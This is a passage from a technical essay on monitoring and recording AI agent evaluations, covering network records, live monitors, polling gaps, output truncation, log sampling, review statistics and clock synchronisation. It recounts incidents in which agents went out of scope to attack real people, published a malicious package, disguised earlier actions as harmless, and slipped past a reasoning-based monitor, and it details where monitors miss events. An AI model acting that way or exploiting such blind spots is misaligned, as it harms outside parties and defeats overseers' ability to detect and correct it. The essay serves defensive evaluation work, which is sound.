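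Keeping such records only for evaluations that use the internet would have missed these runs, because everyone believed they were offline. The records are most valuable for runs where nobody expects them to contain anything, and they also take up the least space in those runs.

An empty list of connections could mean that none took place or that the recorder wasn't working. The test connection in the configuration record can distinguish the two. The harness tries to reach a harmless outside address, which the network should block. If the attempt succeeds, the harness cancels the run before the agent starts. If the attempt fails but doesn't appear in the record, the recorder is faulty. A check like this could have exposed the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's incidents before the agent's first action, but only if the test used the same network route as the agent.

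A network record of a connection to an outside company's server shows that the agent left its sandbox, but not whether it read a public page or broke in. Judging what happened would still have required the transcripts, but for far fewer runs. Somebody would also have had to keep the January network records until August.

The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so who records the traffic is also a contractual matter. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

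### Was missing monitoring the main failure?

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have wrongly treated the 2026 incidents as the same kind of event. OpenAI's agents escaped containment. Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected their tests to the internet, while AISI did so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he told Scientific American.

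The Anthropic runs support his view. Each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and an alarm on the first unexpected connection could have ended each one soon after it went online. Monitoring would also have worked without anyone predicting what the agent would do. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, described AISI's test as reasonable practice but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

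AISI gives a broader explanation, in which the agents persistently pursued a hard goal and, in some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI had also left internet access open and had not told the agents to avoid using it against outsiders. It says this risk was once tolerable but admits that it failed to reconsider the decision as models improved. Its technical report also lists the disabled safeguards among five possible factors, according to Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

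The faulty prompts can't fully explain why agents went out of scope, because some did so even when they had the information needed to solve the challenge properly. Internet access, however, was necessary for all the actions against real people. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly stressed the human decisions involved: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

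Martin's remark needs some qualification in AISI's case, since general monitoring did eventually catch the agent. AISI lacked monitoring that could recognise an out-of-scope action. Such monitoring depends on the task's design, because someone has to decide which systems and actions are in scope before a monitor can enforce the boundary. The rule is easy to write when agents are allowed no internet access at all, as in Anthropic's tests, but it takes much more work when they may download tools but not contact people.

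Monitoring also acts later than isolation, so it can shorten an incident but can't prevent the first one unless it can block actions. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. So although Martin is right about what the incidents had in common, missing monitoring explains how long they lasted better than why they began.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluation activity.

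### Recording a run and stopping one

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses "oversight" to mean both the ability to follow agents as they work and the ability to work out afterwards how an incident happened. These abilities need different instrumentation, even when they rely on the same channels.

A recorder should interfere as little as possible and keep as much as it can, because investigators don't know in advance what they will need. AISI, for example, was able to search old transcripts for behaviour it had not been looking for when it saved them. But a recording can't prevent anything until someone reads it, as Anthropic's January incident shows.

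A live monitor can work with less information, but it has to interpret that information quickly and be able to act on it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. The monitor may hold an action until a check finishes, or let it proceed and raise an alarm afterwards. A late alarm hardly matters for an edit inside the sandbox, because the evaluator can discard the sandbox, but it matters a great deal for anything that leaves the sandbox. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, 15 outside systems installed the malicious package that the model had published.

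False alarms do more damage when a monitor can stop a run. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, independently each time, and ends the run whenever it flags one. It would end 63% of harmless runs with 1,000 actions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The same error rate would be tolerable in a later review, where each false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reader's time. Evaluators can reduce the damage by having the monitor pause the run for a person to check. They should also log every alarm and interruption, since an agent that waited an hour for approval, or received an error when the monitor blocked its command, did not have the same test as agents that ran uninterrupted.

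Anthropic tested whether its current monitors would have caught its incidents. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the filters that stop dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. New offline monitors, which read the chain of thought, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning.

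Fixed rules on system channels don't have that weakness. For example, a rule that stops an offline run when data reaches a public address doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. But such a rule can't detect misuse of a permitted connection, so a judge model is more useful for that. A model reviewing transcripts might also do better if it had the network record, although Anthropic's test doesn't show whether that would have changed the verdict on Mythos 5.

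Someone also has to be able to stop the test. *Securing AI testing environments*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate in November 2026, counts monitoring as part of the testing harness. It recommends that organisations test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or end a test. It also advises giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

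Isolating a machine is usually better than deleting it, because its memory and temporary files may hold evidence that no other channel recorded. Shutting down the sandbox also doesn't undo what the agent did outside it. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left on the site and to notify the users it had contacted. In a case like this, investigators need to copy the posts and account histories before the clean-up begins, particularly because the agent had already edited some of its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

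## Sampling, truncation and how much of the record is read

Copying evidence before a clean-up helps only if a recorder captured that evidence. Some recorders check the sandbox only at intervals, and others shorten what they store. Even when a log is complete, reviewers might not read the part that matters. Evaluators can estimate how much they are likely to miss in each of these ways.

### How fast to sample a moving signal

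In the accelerometer example, a 400 Hz hum sampled 200 times a second looked like a steady acceleration. More often, aliasing produces a false slow signal. A 60 Hz vibration sampled 50 times a second completes 1.2 cycles between readings, so each reading falls a fifth of a cycle later in the wave than the one before. Every five readings trace one false cycle, so the vibration looks like 10 Hz.

According to the sampling theorem, regular readings capture a signal only if their rate exceeds twice the highest frequency present, including any noise. At 50 readings a second, the limit is 25 Hz, and vibrations at 10, 40, 60 and 90 Hz can all produce the same readings. Engineers therefore filter out higher frequencies before sampling, but Bever (1991), in *Digital Signal Conditioning for Flight Test*, notes that they can't always do so electronically. With scanning pressure transducers, for example,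 the only available filter is the mechanics of the pressure lines.

Imperfect filters and lost amplitude are both reasons to sample well above the minimum rate. Bever illustrates the loss of amplitude with an 8 Hz signal sampled exactly 16 times a second. The signal appears at full size if the readings fall on its peaks, disappears if they fall where it crosses zero, and appears too small at any other timing.

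The same problem continues at higher rates, though it becomes less severe. With *N* readings per cycle, the worst case is two readings equally far from a peak, each of which shows cos(180°/*N*) of its height:

| Readings per cycle | Share of the peak recorded in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 95% |

In theory, interpolation can recover the full height at any rate above two readings per cycle, but it needs a long recording and a nearly perfect filter. Engineers usually take four or five readings per cycle instead, and Bever sees little benefit in more.

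### Checking the sandbox at intervals

A harness can log every message and tool call because they are discrete, so it doesn't need to sample them. But evaluators often sample the state of the environment, such as the running processes or the files on disk, by checking it at intervals (polling).

If a process lasts *d* seconds and starts at a random moment, a check every *T* seconds catches it with probability *d*/*T*, as long as *d* is less than *T*. A check every 60 seconds therefore catches a five-second process about 8% of the time. If the agent runs ten such processes at unrelated times, the checks still have a 42% chance of missing them all. Checking every five seconds would catch these processes, but many commands finish in a fraction of a second.

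Snapshots taken between tool calls always miss a file that the agent creates and deletes within one call, because their timing follows the agent's activity. Checks at fixed times can have the same problem. For example, a check made 30 seconds past each minute will always miss a job that runs only for the first five seconds of the minute. Randomly varying the interval between checks prevents this.

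Polling can also produce false slow patterns. If a program's memory use rises and falls every 50 seconds and the evaluator reads it once a minute, the readings will rise and fall every five minutes. An engineer might then waste time looking for a cause that recurs every five minutes.

Channels that are checked at intervals can miss a brief process, which may be what an evaluator is looking for. They should therefore record events as they happen, as a kernel recorder does when a program starts or opens a file. Flight test engineers can filter out fast vibrations because they don't need them, but filtering can't help an evaluator catch a brief process. For quantities such as memory and network traffic, running totals and peak values also work. A counter of bytes sent keeps counting between checks, so a late reading still gives the total, but not when the bytes were sent.

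Event recorders can still lose events that come too close together. Bever notes that a particle detector may count several particles as one if they arrive at nearly the same time. Similarly, inotify, the Linux service that reports file changes, merges identical events waiting in its queue. If the queue fills, it drops further events and inserts an overflow marker. The log should keep that marker, because without it a very busy period could look quiet.

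### Shortened output

A single command can print more text than a model can accept, so most scaffolds shorten long tool output. Shortening the output before the model reads it changes the test, because the agent has less information to work with. Shortening it only in the log doesn't affect the agent, but reviewers can't read everything the agent read.

Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation harness, passes the model at most 16 KiB (16,384 bytes) of output from each tool call by default, according to UK AISI's *Options*. The log entry for the call records the output's size before and after any truncation, but a separate entry for the sandbox operation keeps only 100 lines, as UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* explains.

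Which entry loses text depends on the output's line count and total size. If a command prints 150 lines of 80 characters, the model receives all of the roughly 12,000 bytes, but the sandbox entry loses 50 lines. If the command prints a single line of 50,000 characters, the sandbox entry keeps it whole and the model receives less than a third. If output exceeds both limits, there may be no complete copy of it anywhere.

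Other agents have different limits. The developer blog post *Silent Tool Truncation* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives 10 KiB or 256 lines for OpenAI's Codex and 25,000 tokens for Claude Code. At about four characters per token, a rule of thumb from the software company Pydantic, Claude Code's limit is roughly 100,000 characters. Claude Code would therefore receive all of a 60,000-character test report, and Codex about a sixth of it. An evaluator comparing the two might mistake this for a difference in the models' ability to debug.

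Reviewers need both the full output and the version the model received. Suppose the agent repairing the login system runs the project's tests, and the harness cuts out the only line that reports a failure. The agent then says that every test passed. A reviewer's conclusion would depend on what the log kept:

| Output in the log | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Full version only | The agent saw the failure and lied about it |
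| Shortened version only | No test failed |
| Both versions, with a marker | The harness hid the failure from the agent |

Truncated output needs a marker because output that stops at the end of a line can look complete. Google Cloud traces have a simple one for text, a field that gives the number of bytes removed, or zero if nothing was cut. A more useful marker would also show where the cut was and where to find the full text.

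Some scaffolds already save the full text of a long tool output so that the agent can read more of it. LangChain's message template *TOO_LARGE_TOOL_MSG* gives the model the start and end of the output, the number of lines cut from the middle, and the path of a file with the complete result. Evaluators should keep their own copy of such files if the agent can edit them.

Pydantic's *tool output limits* describes a similar option and two that keep no copy. With those two, the model is told to rerun the tool if it needs the missing text. An evaluator can't rely on rerunning the tool later, because a web page may have changed, and a command that sent an email would send it again.

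A truncation marker that the model can read also affects the test, because an agent that knows text is missing can ask for it. The configuration record should therefore include the limit and whether the agent was told about cuts. It should also include the harness version. UK AISI's *Changelog* shows that in October 2026 Inspect began applying its output limit to some additional tools. After that update, an agent using those tools might receive less text even if the evaluator had changed no settings.

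Live monitors can also receive less of a tool's output than the model does. LangChain's *HOOK TOOL OUTPUT LIMIT* describes a limit on how much tool output is sent to auditing software, although the tool's arguments are sent in full. A monitor that relied on this feed could miss a malicious instruction near the end of a long web page, even if the agent had read it.

### Why keeping a fraction of traces fails

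Companies that run busy online services often store only a fraction of their traces. *Sampling*, a guide to the widely used monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, says that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less commonly represents the rest very accurately. Head sampling, the usual method, decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace, often based on its ID. Tail sampling decides once most or all of the trace is available, so it can keep every trace that contains an error.

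A small sample works well for measuring something common. If 5% of a million requests are slow, a random 1% sample contains 10,000 requests and estimates that rate with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. But if only one request contains an important event, the sample has a 99% chance of missing it.

Evaluators often care most about rare events. In AISI's July incident, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs. If AISI had kept each log with 1% probability, it would have had a 10% chance of keeping any of those ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Even at 5%, the chance would have been only 40%.

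Tail sampling helps only if someone knows in advance what to look for. Its usual criteria are errors and delays, but an agent may contact a stranger without causing either.

OpenTelemetry's advice also supports keeping all evaluation runs. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces per second, especially when most are healthy and similar, and says sampling may be unsuitable at tens of small traces per second or fewer. Agent runs produce much larger traces, but far fewer of them, and the traces vary a lot. If evaluators can't afford to keep every log in their main system, they can move some to cheaper storage instead of deleting them.

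UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. This is enough to check that the connection works, and the log still contains the messages in Inspect's own format. But if a fault in the raw requests appears only after step 300, the log may contain no example of it. Inspect can be set to save the raw request and response for every call.

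### The odds of missing a rare event

Keeping every run doesn't mean that anyone will read it. A reviewer who reads some of the logs is sampling too, and can calculate the chance of missing something. Suppose *K* of *N* runs contain an event and the reviewer reads *n* runs chosen at random. The chance of reading none of the *K* is:

P(none) = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

The denominator counts all possible selections of *n* runs, and the numerator counts those that avoid the event. With the numbers from AISI's incident, a reviewer who read 12 of the 122 runs would have had a 34% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An event that occurred in only one run would be much easier to miss:

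| Runs read out of 122 | Chance of missing an event in 10 runs | Chance of missing an event in 1 run |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 34% | 90% |
| 31 | 4.7% | 75% |
| 44 | 0.9% | 64% |
| 61 | 0.07% | 50% |

Reading a quarter of the runs is therefore usually enough to discover that a problem exists, but not to find the worst case.

The reviewer also has to decide what to conclude from finding nothing. If an event has probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. For all but small samples, the answer is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three:

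| Runs read, all clean | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 122 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even if a reviewer reads all 122 runs and finds no instance of an event, it could still occur in up to about 2.5% of future runs. To support a claim that an agent does something in fewer than one run in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs in which the agent never does it.

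The rule assumes that the reader recognises every event. If a reader catches only 80% of them, the limit for 300 clean runs rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The rule also assumes that runs are independent, so it doesn't hold if agents leave each other messages, as they did in the AISI incident.

Events also tend to cluster by model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected. A random sample of 12 of those runs would have had a 3.6% chance of missing all nine. GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run among 35, and a random sample of 12 would have had a 66% chance of missing it. A reviewer making claims about each model therefore needs a large enough sample from each. If a mixed sample includes only four runs of one model, and all four are clean, the true rate of affected runs for that model could still be as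 high as 53%.

Reviewers often choose to read runs that look suspicious, perhaps because a judge model flagged them or the score was unexpectedly high. Reading these runs finds more problems than reading random ones, but it can't show how common the problems are. A better plan is to read all the flagged runs and a random sample of the others. If a problem appears in none of 30 randomly chosen unflagged runs, it probably affects no more than about 10% of the unflagged runs.

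### Reading part of a long run

Reviewers may not finish reading even one log from a long run. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for navigating such logs and applies it to an AI research task that Claude Opus 4.7 performed. The agents generated almost 13 million tokens, or about 52 million characters. At six characters per word and 250 words per minute, a person would need about 580 hours to read them, which is more than 14 working weeks.

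Sub-agents produced 89% of those tokens, so someone who read only the main agent's output would read about a ninth of the text. That portion would also be unrepresentative, because it contains the instructions the main agent gave its sub-agents but little of the work they did.

*Transect* has a judge model label all 580 of the main agent's outputs and places the labels on a timeline with links to the source text, so a reviewer can go straight to the relevant parts. Only two outputs received the label "Hypothesising", and none received "Analysis design". The rule of three can't be applied to that zero because each output receives only one main label, and the judge could have detected some analysis design in an output but given it a different label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

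### A storage budget for one long run

Storing a run is much easier than reading it. The table gives the estimated uncompressed size of the *Transect* run's records, assuming that the run lasted 24 hours, the main agent's requests averaged 100,000 tokens, and a kernel recorder logged 200 events per second at 200 bytes each. The counts of tokens, outputs and tool calls come from Pilditch and colleagues, and the output limits come from Inspect.

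| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text generated by all agents | 13 million tokens × 4 bytes | 52 MB |
| Main agent's requests, each saved in full | 580 × 100,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 232 MB |
| Main agent's tool output, as shortened for the model | 554 calls × 16 KiB | Up to 9 MB |
| The same tool output in full | 554 calls × 20 MiB | Up to 11.6 GB |
| Kernel events | 200 × 200 bytes × 86,400 seconds | 3.5 GB |

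The 20 MiB figure comes from UK AISI's *Custom Tools*, which limits each of a command's two output streams to 10 MiB. Real commands rarely print that much, so the total of about 15 GB is probably far too high for these channels. But the table leaves out the sub-agents' requests and tool calls, as well as disk snapshots, which could be larger than everything else combined.

Even at 15 GB each, 122 runs would take up less than 2 TB. If storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping them would cost less than $40 a month. Saving money on storage is therefore a poor reason to discard runs or cut tool output from the log.

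Software can also reduce these sizes without losing data. Logs in Inspect's compressed format are typically an eighth the size of plain text files. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored repeated messages only once and used better compression, which together made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller. The saving grows with the length of the run. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, storing each message once would reduce storage by a factor of about 500.

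Some of Inspect's logs reach several gigabytes, so analysts may have to load one run at a time. Inspect also keeps diagnostic files, which record how long operations took and which commands hung. In October 2026, UK AISI fixed a fault that had made these files grow to many gigabytes. AISI keeps them for only the last ten evaluations, so an evaluator who may need them later has to copy them into the main archive.

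## Putting all records on one clock

An archive of every channel is still hard to use if reviewers can't tell which events belong together. When a network gateway logs a connection at 10:00:02, a reviewer needs to know which tool call was running at that moment, but the gateway and the harness use different clocks. Flight test engineers had the same problem with the many channels on a test aircraft, and IRIG 106 describes their solution.

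### How a flight recorder keeps time

The recorder has a crystal oscillator that ticks ten million times a second and a counter that adds one at every tick. Under the *Recorder Data Packet Format Standard* (2022), the chapter of IRIG 106 that now defines the packets, this counter runs freely for the whole recording and serves every channel. The recorder writes the counter's value into the header of each packet, so an analyst can directly compare the times of packets from different channels.

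One tick lasts 100 nanoseconds, which is the resolution of the time stamps. The counter has 48 bits and returns to zero after 2⁴⁸ ticks:

2⁴⁸ / 10⁷ ≈ 28.1 million seconds ≈ 326 days

A 32-bit counter would return to zero after about seven minutes. Even with a 48-bit counter, software has to handle a return to zero during a flight, because a recorder may start its counter at a random value.

A count alone doesn't give the time of day, so the recorder treats clock time, from a source such as GPS, as another channel. At least once a second, it stores a time packet that pairs the clock time with the counter's value at that instant. In an example from *Data File Interpretation*, a time packet pairs a count of 1,000,000 with 12:30:25.000, so a data packet with a count of 1,150,000 came 150,000 ticks later, at 12:30:25.015.

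A time packet must be the first live data in the file, preceded only by the setup record. Software can then read the file from the start and convert each count as it goes.

The recorder needs both the counter and the clock. The clock can jump, for example when a GPS receiver first locks on partway through a recording. If it jumps forward three seconds between two events that are 0.2 seconds apart, they will seem 3.2 seconds apart, but their counts will still give the right interval. The counter drifts, however. A good crystal gains or loses about 10 parts per million, or 36 milliseconds an hour, so analysts should convert each count with a nearby time packet instead of the first one in the file. Counts from different recorders also can't be compared directly. Glass (2007) points out in *IRIG 106 Chapter 10 Standardizes MIL-STD-1553 Data Recording* that engineers need absolute time to match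 data from several recorders or sites.

Time packets also record where the time came from. If the recorder loses an external source, it has to label its time as internal until it regains the signal. The type of source also matters because two correct clocks can disagree. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use, includes leap seconds, while the more precise Precision Time Protocol does not. The two have differed by 37 seconds since 2017.

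### The clocks in an agent run

An agent evaluation has at least five clocks. The harness timestamps messages with its machine's clock, a recorder in the sandbox uses the sandbox's clock, and the gateway logs connections with a third. The model provider and any outside services have their own.

These clocks can differ by more than evaluators expect. In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran an AI pipeline on several servers in one rack. They set the clocks by hand, but automatic synchronisation services sometimes put them out of sync again, in some cases by more than 600 milliseconds.

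Suppose two agents, A and B, reach the internet through one gateway that can't tell their sandboxes apart. The gateway's clock is 2 seconds fast, and each tool call lasts half a second. The table gives times in seconds after 10:00:00.

| Tool call | Time on harness clock | Connection opened | Gateway's time stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A installs a package | 0.0–0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| A downloads a manual | 1.0–1.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
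| B runs the project's tests | 2.0–2.5 | None | None |
| A lists its files | 3.0–3.5 | None | None |

A reviewer who matches the records by time will attribute the first connection to the wrong agent (B, through its tests) and the second to the wrong call (A's file listing). Neither mistake is obvious, because each connection's timestamp falls within a tool call.

Gateways can often distinguish sandboxes by network address, but outside investigators can't always do the same. Between May and July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs the episode from the wiki's records. The 14,591 archived edits came from 14,277 different addresses, so the addresses were useless for identifying agents.

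Each agent's environment supplied a fictitious date and a task clock that governed its deadlines. During normal work, the task clock advanced at a median of 0.435 times the real rate, or about 26 minutes per real hour, and it jumped ahead when an agent used a wait command. The wiki put the real time on every edit, and Lütje thinks this is why the agents came to use the wiki as a shared clock.

In one group of tasks, agents with the same speed settings made their last edits within two minutes of each other on the task clock, although they ran for very different lengths of real time. About a hundred agents looked for a fixed real-time cut-off and never found one. Evaluators should therefore record which clock each deadline refers to.

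An agent with enough privileges can also change its sandbox's clock. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined agent systems and found none with a trusted time source that the agent's side could not set. Evaluators can avoid this problem by taking times from a recorder outside the sandbox. Signing the timestamps makes later changes to them detectable.

### Correcting the times

Computers have an equivalent of the flight recorder's counter, called a monotonic clock, which never runs backwards. It is the right clock for measuring durations because corrections to the ordinary clock don't affect it. If a correction moves the ordinary clock back by 600 milliseconds during a 500-millisecond tool call, the call will appear to last −100 milliseconds. But the monotonic clock's starting point is arbitrary, so readings from two machines aren't comparable. A harness can log both clocks together once a minute,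 which serves the same purpose as a time packet.

To compare times between machines, evaluators should synchronise the clocks and log the offset that remains. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' actions, used a monotonic clock for durations and ordinary clock time to decide whether a permission was still valid. The system did not record the offset between the machines, so nobody can calculate the size of the error in those checks.

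Measuring an offset takes one exchange of messages. The harness sends a message at *t*₁ on its own clock. The gateway receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃, both on the gateway's clock, and the reply arrives at *t*₄ on the harness's clock. Then:

offset = [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] / 2

With times of 0.000, 2.020, 2.021 and 0.041 seconds, the offset is (2.020 + 1.980) / 2 = 2.000 seconds. The formula assumes that the message and the reply took equally long. Together they spent 40 milliseconds in transit, so the calculated offset can be wrong by at most 20 milliseconds.

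One measurement isn't enough for a long run, because clocks drift. AISI's timeline of the July 2026 incident covers 34.5 hours, in which an unsynchronised clock that drifts by 10 parts per million would gain or lose 1.2 seconds. Errors can also add up, so if the sandbox and gateway clocks are each within 50 milliseconds of the harness clock, they may be as much as 100 milliseconds apart. *Before Agents Act* (2026) recommends allowing for this doubled error when two observers compare their times directly.

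Evaluators can't synchronise an outside website's clock with their own, but most web servers include the time in their responses, to the nearest second. Logging that time alongside the local time gives a rough offset between the two clocks.

### Matching records by identifier

Identifiers are more reliable than times for connecting records. The harness gives each tool call a unique number, called a correlation identifier, and attaches it to every request that results from the call. Each service that handles the request writes the number in its log. In the example above, the identifier would link A's installation to its own connection even though the gateway's clock was wrong.

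The match also shows how far off the gateway's clock is. The gateway recorded the connection at 2.2 seconds, but the identifier shows that it happened during a call that ran from 0.0 to 0.5 seconds. The gateway's clock is therefore between 1.7 and 2.2 seconds fast, and further matches would narrow the range.

Some requests will lack an identifier, because software that the agent installs may not pass it on. A gateway also can't read an identifier inside an encrypted request unless it decrypts the traffic. If each run has its own proxy credentials, the gateway can at least identify the agent, and the sandbox's process records may then show which call made the request. An agent could also attach another call's identifier to a request, so the gateway should confirm which run the request came from using something the agent can't change, such as the network interface it arrived on.

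Each span can also store the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. A model response might be the parent of a tool call, which is the parent of a process, which is the parent of a connection. These links show that a parent started before its child, even if their timestamps are in the wrong order, but not which of two processes started by the same call came first.

Parent links can also expose bad clocks, since no operation can start before its parent. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar check by shifting the time stamps at one stage of their pipeline and counting messages that seemed to arrive before they were sent. They found no such messages with shifts of up to 3 milliseconds, but clear contradictions at 5. The pipeline's speed and output hardly changed, so ordinary performance monitoring would not have revealed the problem.

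Sharma and colleagues suggest an automatic warning signal for any contradiction in the previous 30 seconds. The log should keep the signal's whole history, because in longer runs the contradictions sometimes became rarer as the clocks drifted.

### Lamport's logical clocks

Parent links order events without using the time at all. In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a more general method, in which each machine keeps a counter, now called a logical clock. The machine adds one for each event and includes the counter's value in every message it sends. On receiving a message, a machine updates its own counter *C* as follows:

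*C* ← max(*C*, *C*ᵣₑ꜀ₑᵢᵥₑ꜀) + 1

Suppose the harness sends A's sandbox a tool call when the harness's counter is at 5 and the sandbox's is at 2. The sandbox's counter moves to 6 when the call arrives, and the file edit that follows is numbered 7. Any event the edit could have caused will have a higher number, because each later event and message adds at least one to the counter.

If event *a* could have caused event *b*, then *C*(*a*) < *C*(*b*), but a lower number doesn't mean that *a* could have caused *b*. If B's sandbox has had no contact with A's and edits a file as its event 9, A's edit has the lower number but can't have caused B's. Logical clocks are therefore best for ruling out causes, because *a* did not cause *b* if *C*(*a*) is equal to or greater than *C*(*b*).

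*AEP* (2026), a communication protocol for agents, orders its evidence by Lamport's rule and uses physical time only for network timeouts. When an agent restarts after a failure, it sets its counter to at least the highest value in its stored ledger, so that new events don't appear older than the ones already there.

The method fails if information travels by a route that doesn't carry the counters. For example, one agent's event 20 might be posting a message on a public wiki, and another agent's event 8 might be reading it. Because 8 is lower than 20, we would wrongly conclude that the post couldn't have influenced the second agent. The wiki's time stamps would put the two events in the right order, but that order alone wouldn't prove influence.

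Lütje had to withdraw a conclusion for this reason. Many agents on the wiki used the same marker to report which round of a task they had reached. The analysis looked at newcomers whose first page did not already contain the marker. Of the newcomers who used the marker, 40.2% had earlier requested another page that contained it, compared with 31.7% of those who did not use it. Lütje first took this as evidence that the marker had spread from agent to agent, but the agents may instead have shared habits or chosen similar pages.

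### How precise the clocks need to be

Sharma and colleagues say that the clock error must be smaller than the shortest gap between any two events the analyst wants to order. They based their limit of a few milliseconds on the time messages took to travel between servers. The model itself took hundreds of milliseconds.

When tool calls last half a second, a clock error of 10 or 20 milliseconds is usually harmless, except for events very close to the start or end of a call. NTP can normally keep clocks this close on a local network. When comparing a run with posts on an outside website, an error of a second is often acceptable if identifiers or account names show who wrote the posts.

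Microseconds matter much more in flight testing than in agent evaluations. If an aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, a 10-millisecond clock error between it and a tracking radar would shift its measured position by 2.5 metres. In an agent evaluation, most events that are microseconds apart happen on the same machine, where one kernel recorder can stamp them all with the same clock. Hacking tasks that depend on tiny timing differences are an exception. If two agents try to change the same database record almost at once, the database's change log will show which succeeded first.

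### Where the time went

Reliable durations let evaluators divide a run's elapsed time into model calls, tools, waiting for the provider and waiting for people. The proportions depend heavily on the task. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that local tools took 62% of the time when agents answered questions from stored documents. On web search tasks, agents spent 49% of the time waiting for web services. Model calls took the most time on coding tasks, but local tools still took 39%.

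A missing measurement can look like a time of zero. *DynAMO* (2026), a study of multi-agent workflows, initially reported that tools took no time because nobody had timed the external calls. Once the researchers timed them, tools' share of the time was about 9%.

Timing a tool call as a whole can also mix different kinds of delay. For 253,391 tool calls by OpenAI's Codex, *TraceLab* (2026) compared the time from request to result with the execution time that the tool runner reported. The calls took 418.1 hours in total, and execution didn't account for 18.6% of that time. The median gap between the two times was only 0.13 seconds, but 1% of calls had gaps of 10 seconds or more. *TraceLab* suggests that waiting for approval caused many of the long gaps, but the data can't separate approval from other delays, such as starting a command shell.

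For some calls, the reported execution time was also longer than the whole call, which should be impossible. The gaps between the two timings add up to 77.8 hours when *TraceLab* counts negative gaps as zero, but the two totals differ by only 76.6 hours. The other 1.2 hours is the total by which execution times exceeded call times. Storing both start and end times for each stage makes such errors easier to trace. It also prevents double counting when sub-agents work in parallel, since two ten-minute model calls may take only ten minutes of real time.

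Grading time needs its own entry. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), grading a trivial coding task with three judge models took 77–86% of the total time. Counting that total as the agent's working time would make the agent seem several times slower than it was.

### When a slow provider fails the agent

The breakdown matters most when a run has a time limit. Providers limit how many requests a customer can send, and UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* calls these rate limits the main constraint on how many model calls a harness can make at once. When the provider rejects a request, the harness waits before trying again, usually longer each time. If the first wait is one second and each wait is double the last, eight rejections in a row add 255 seconds of waiting.

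Suppose an agent does exactly the same work on two days, with a limit of 30 minutes:

| Time spent on | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Successful model calls | 14 min | 14 min |
| Tools | 8 min | 8 min |
| Human approval | 2 min | 2 min |
| Queueing and retries | 1 min | 10 min |
| Total needed | 25 min | 34 min |
| Result | Finishes | Stopped at 30 min |

The harness still grades runs that reach a limit, but UK AISI's *Setting Limits* warns that they are nearly always marked "incorrect". If provider delays stopped 10% of runs at random, an agent that would otherwise pass 60% of tasks would score about 54%.

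Inspect therefore offers a separate limit on working time, which excludes queueing, failed requests and human approval. In the example, the agent works for 22 minutes on both days, so a working-time limit of 25 minutes would let it finish each time.

Working time has its own errors. Inspect doesn't count the time background programs run in the sandbox while the agent waits for approval, so an agent can get some work done without using up its working limit. With some providers, Inspect also can't separate the time a successful request takes from the time spent on earlier retries. Two models from different providers could therefore have the same working limit but different amounts of useful time. UK AISI recommends always setting an ordinary time limit as well, because a run can last much longer than its working limit.

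The definition of working time has also changed. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, an older page, excluded only failed model calls and waits for shared resources from working time, so the two minutes of approval in the example would have counted as work. Working times from different versions of Inspect may not be comparable.

As with token limits, whether to exclude delays depends on the claim. If the claim is that customers will get an answer within 30 minutes, the failure on the busy day is a valid result.

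## Keeping the record intact and open to inspection

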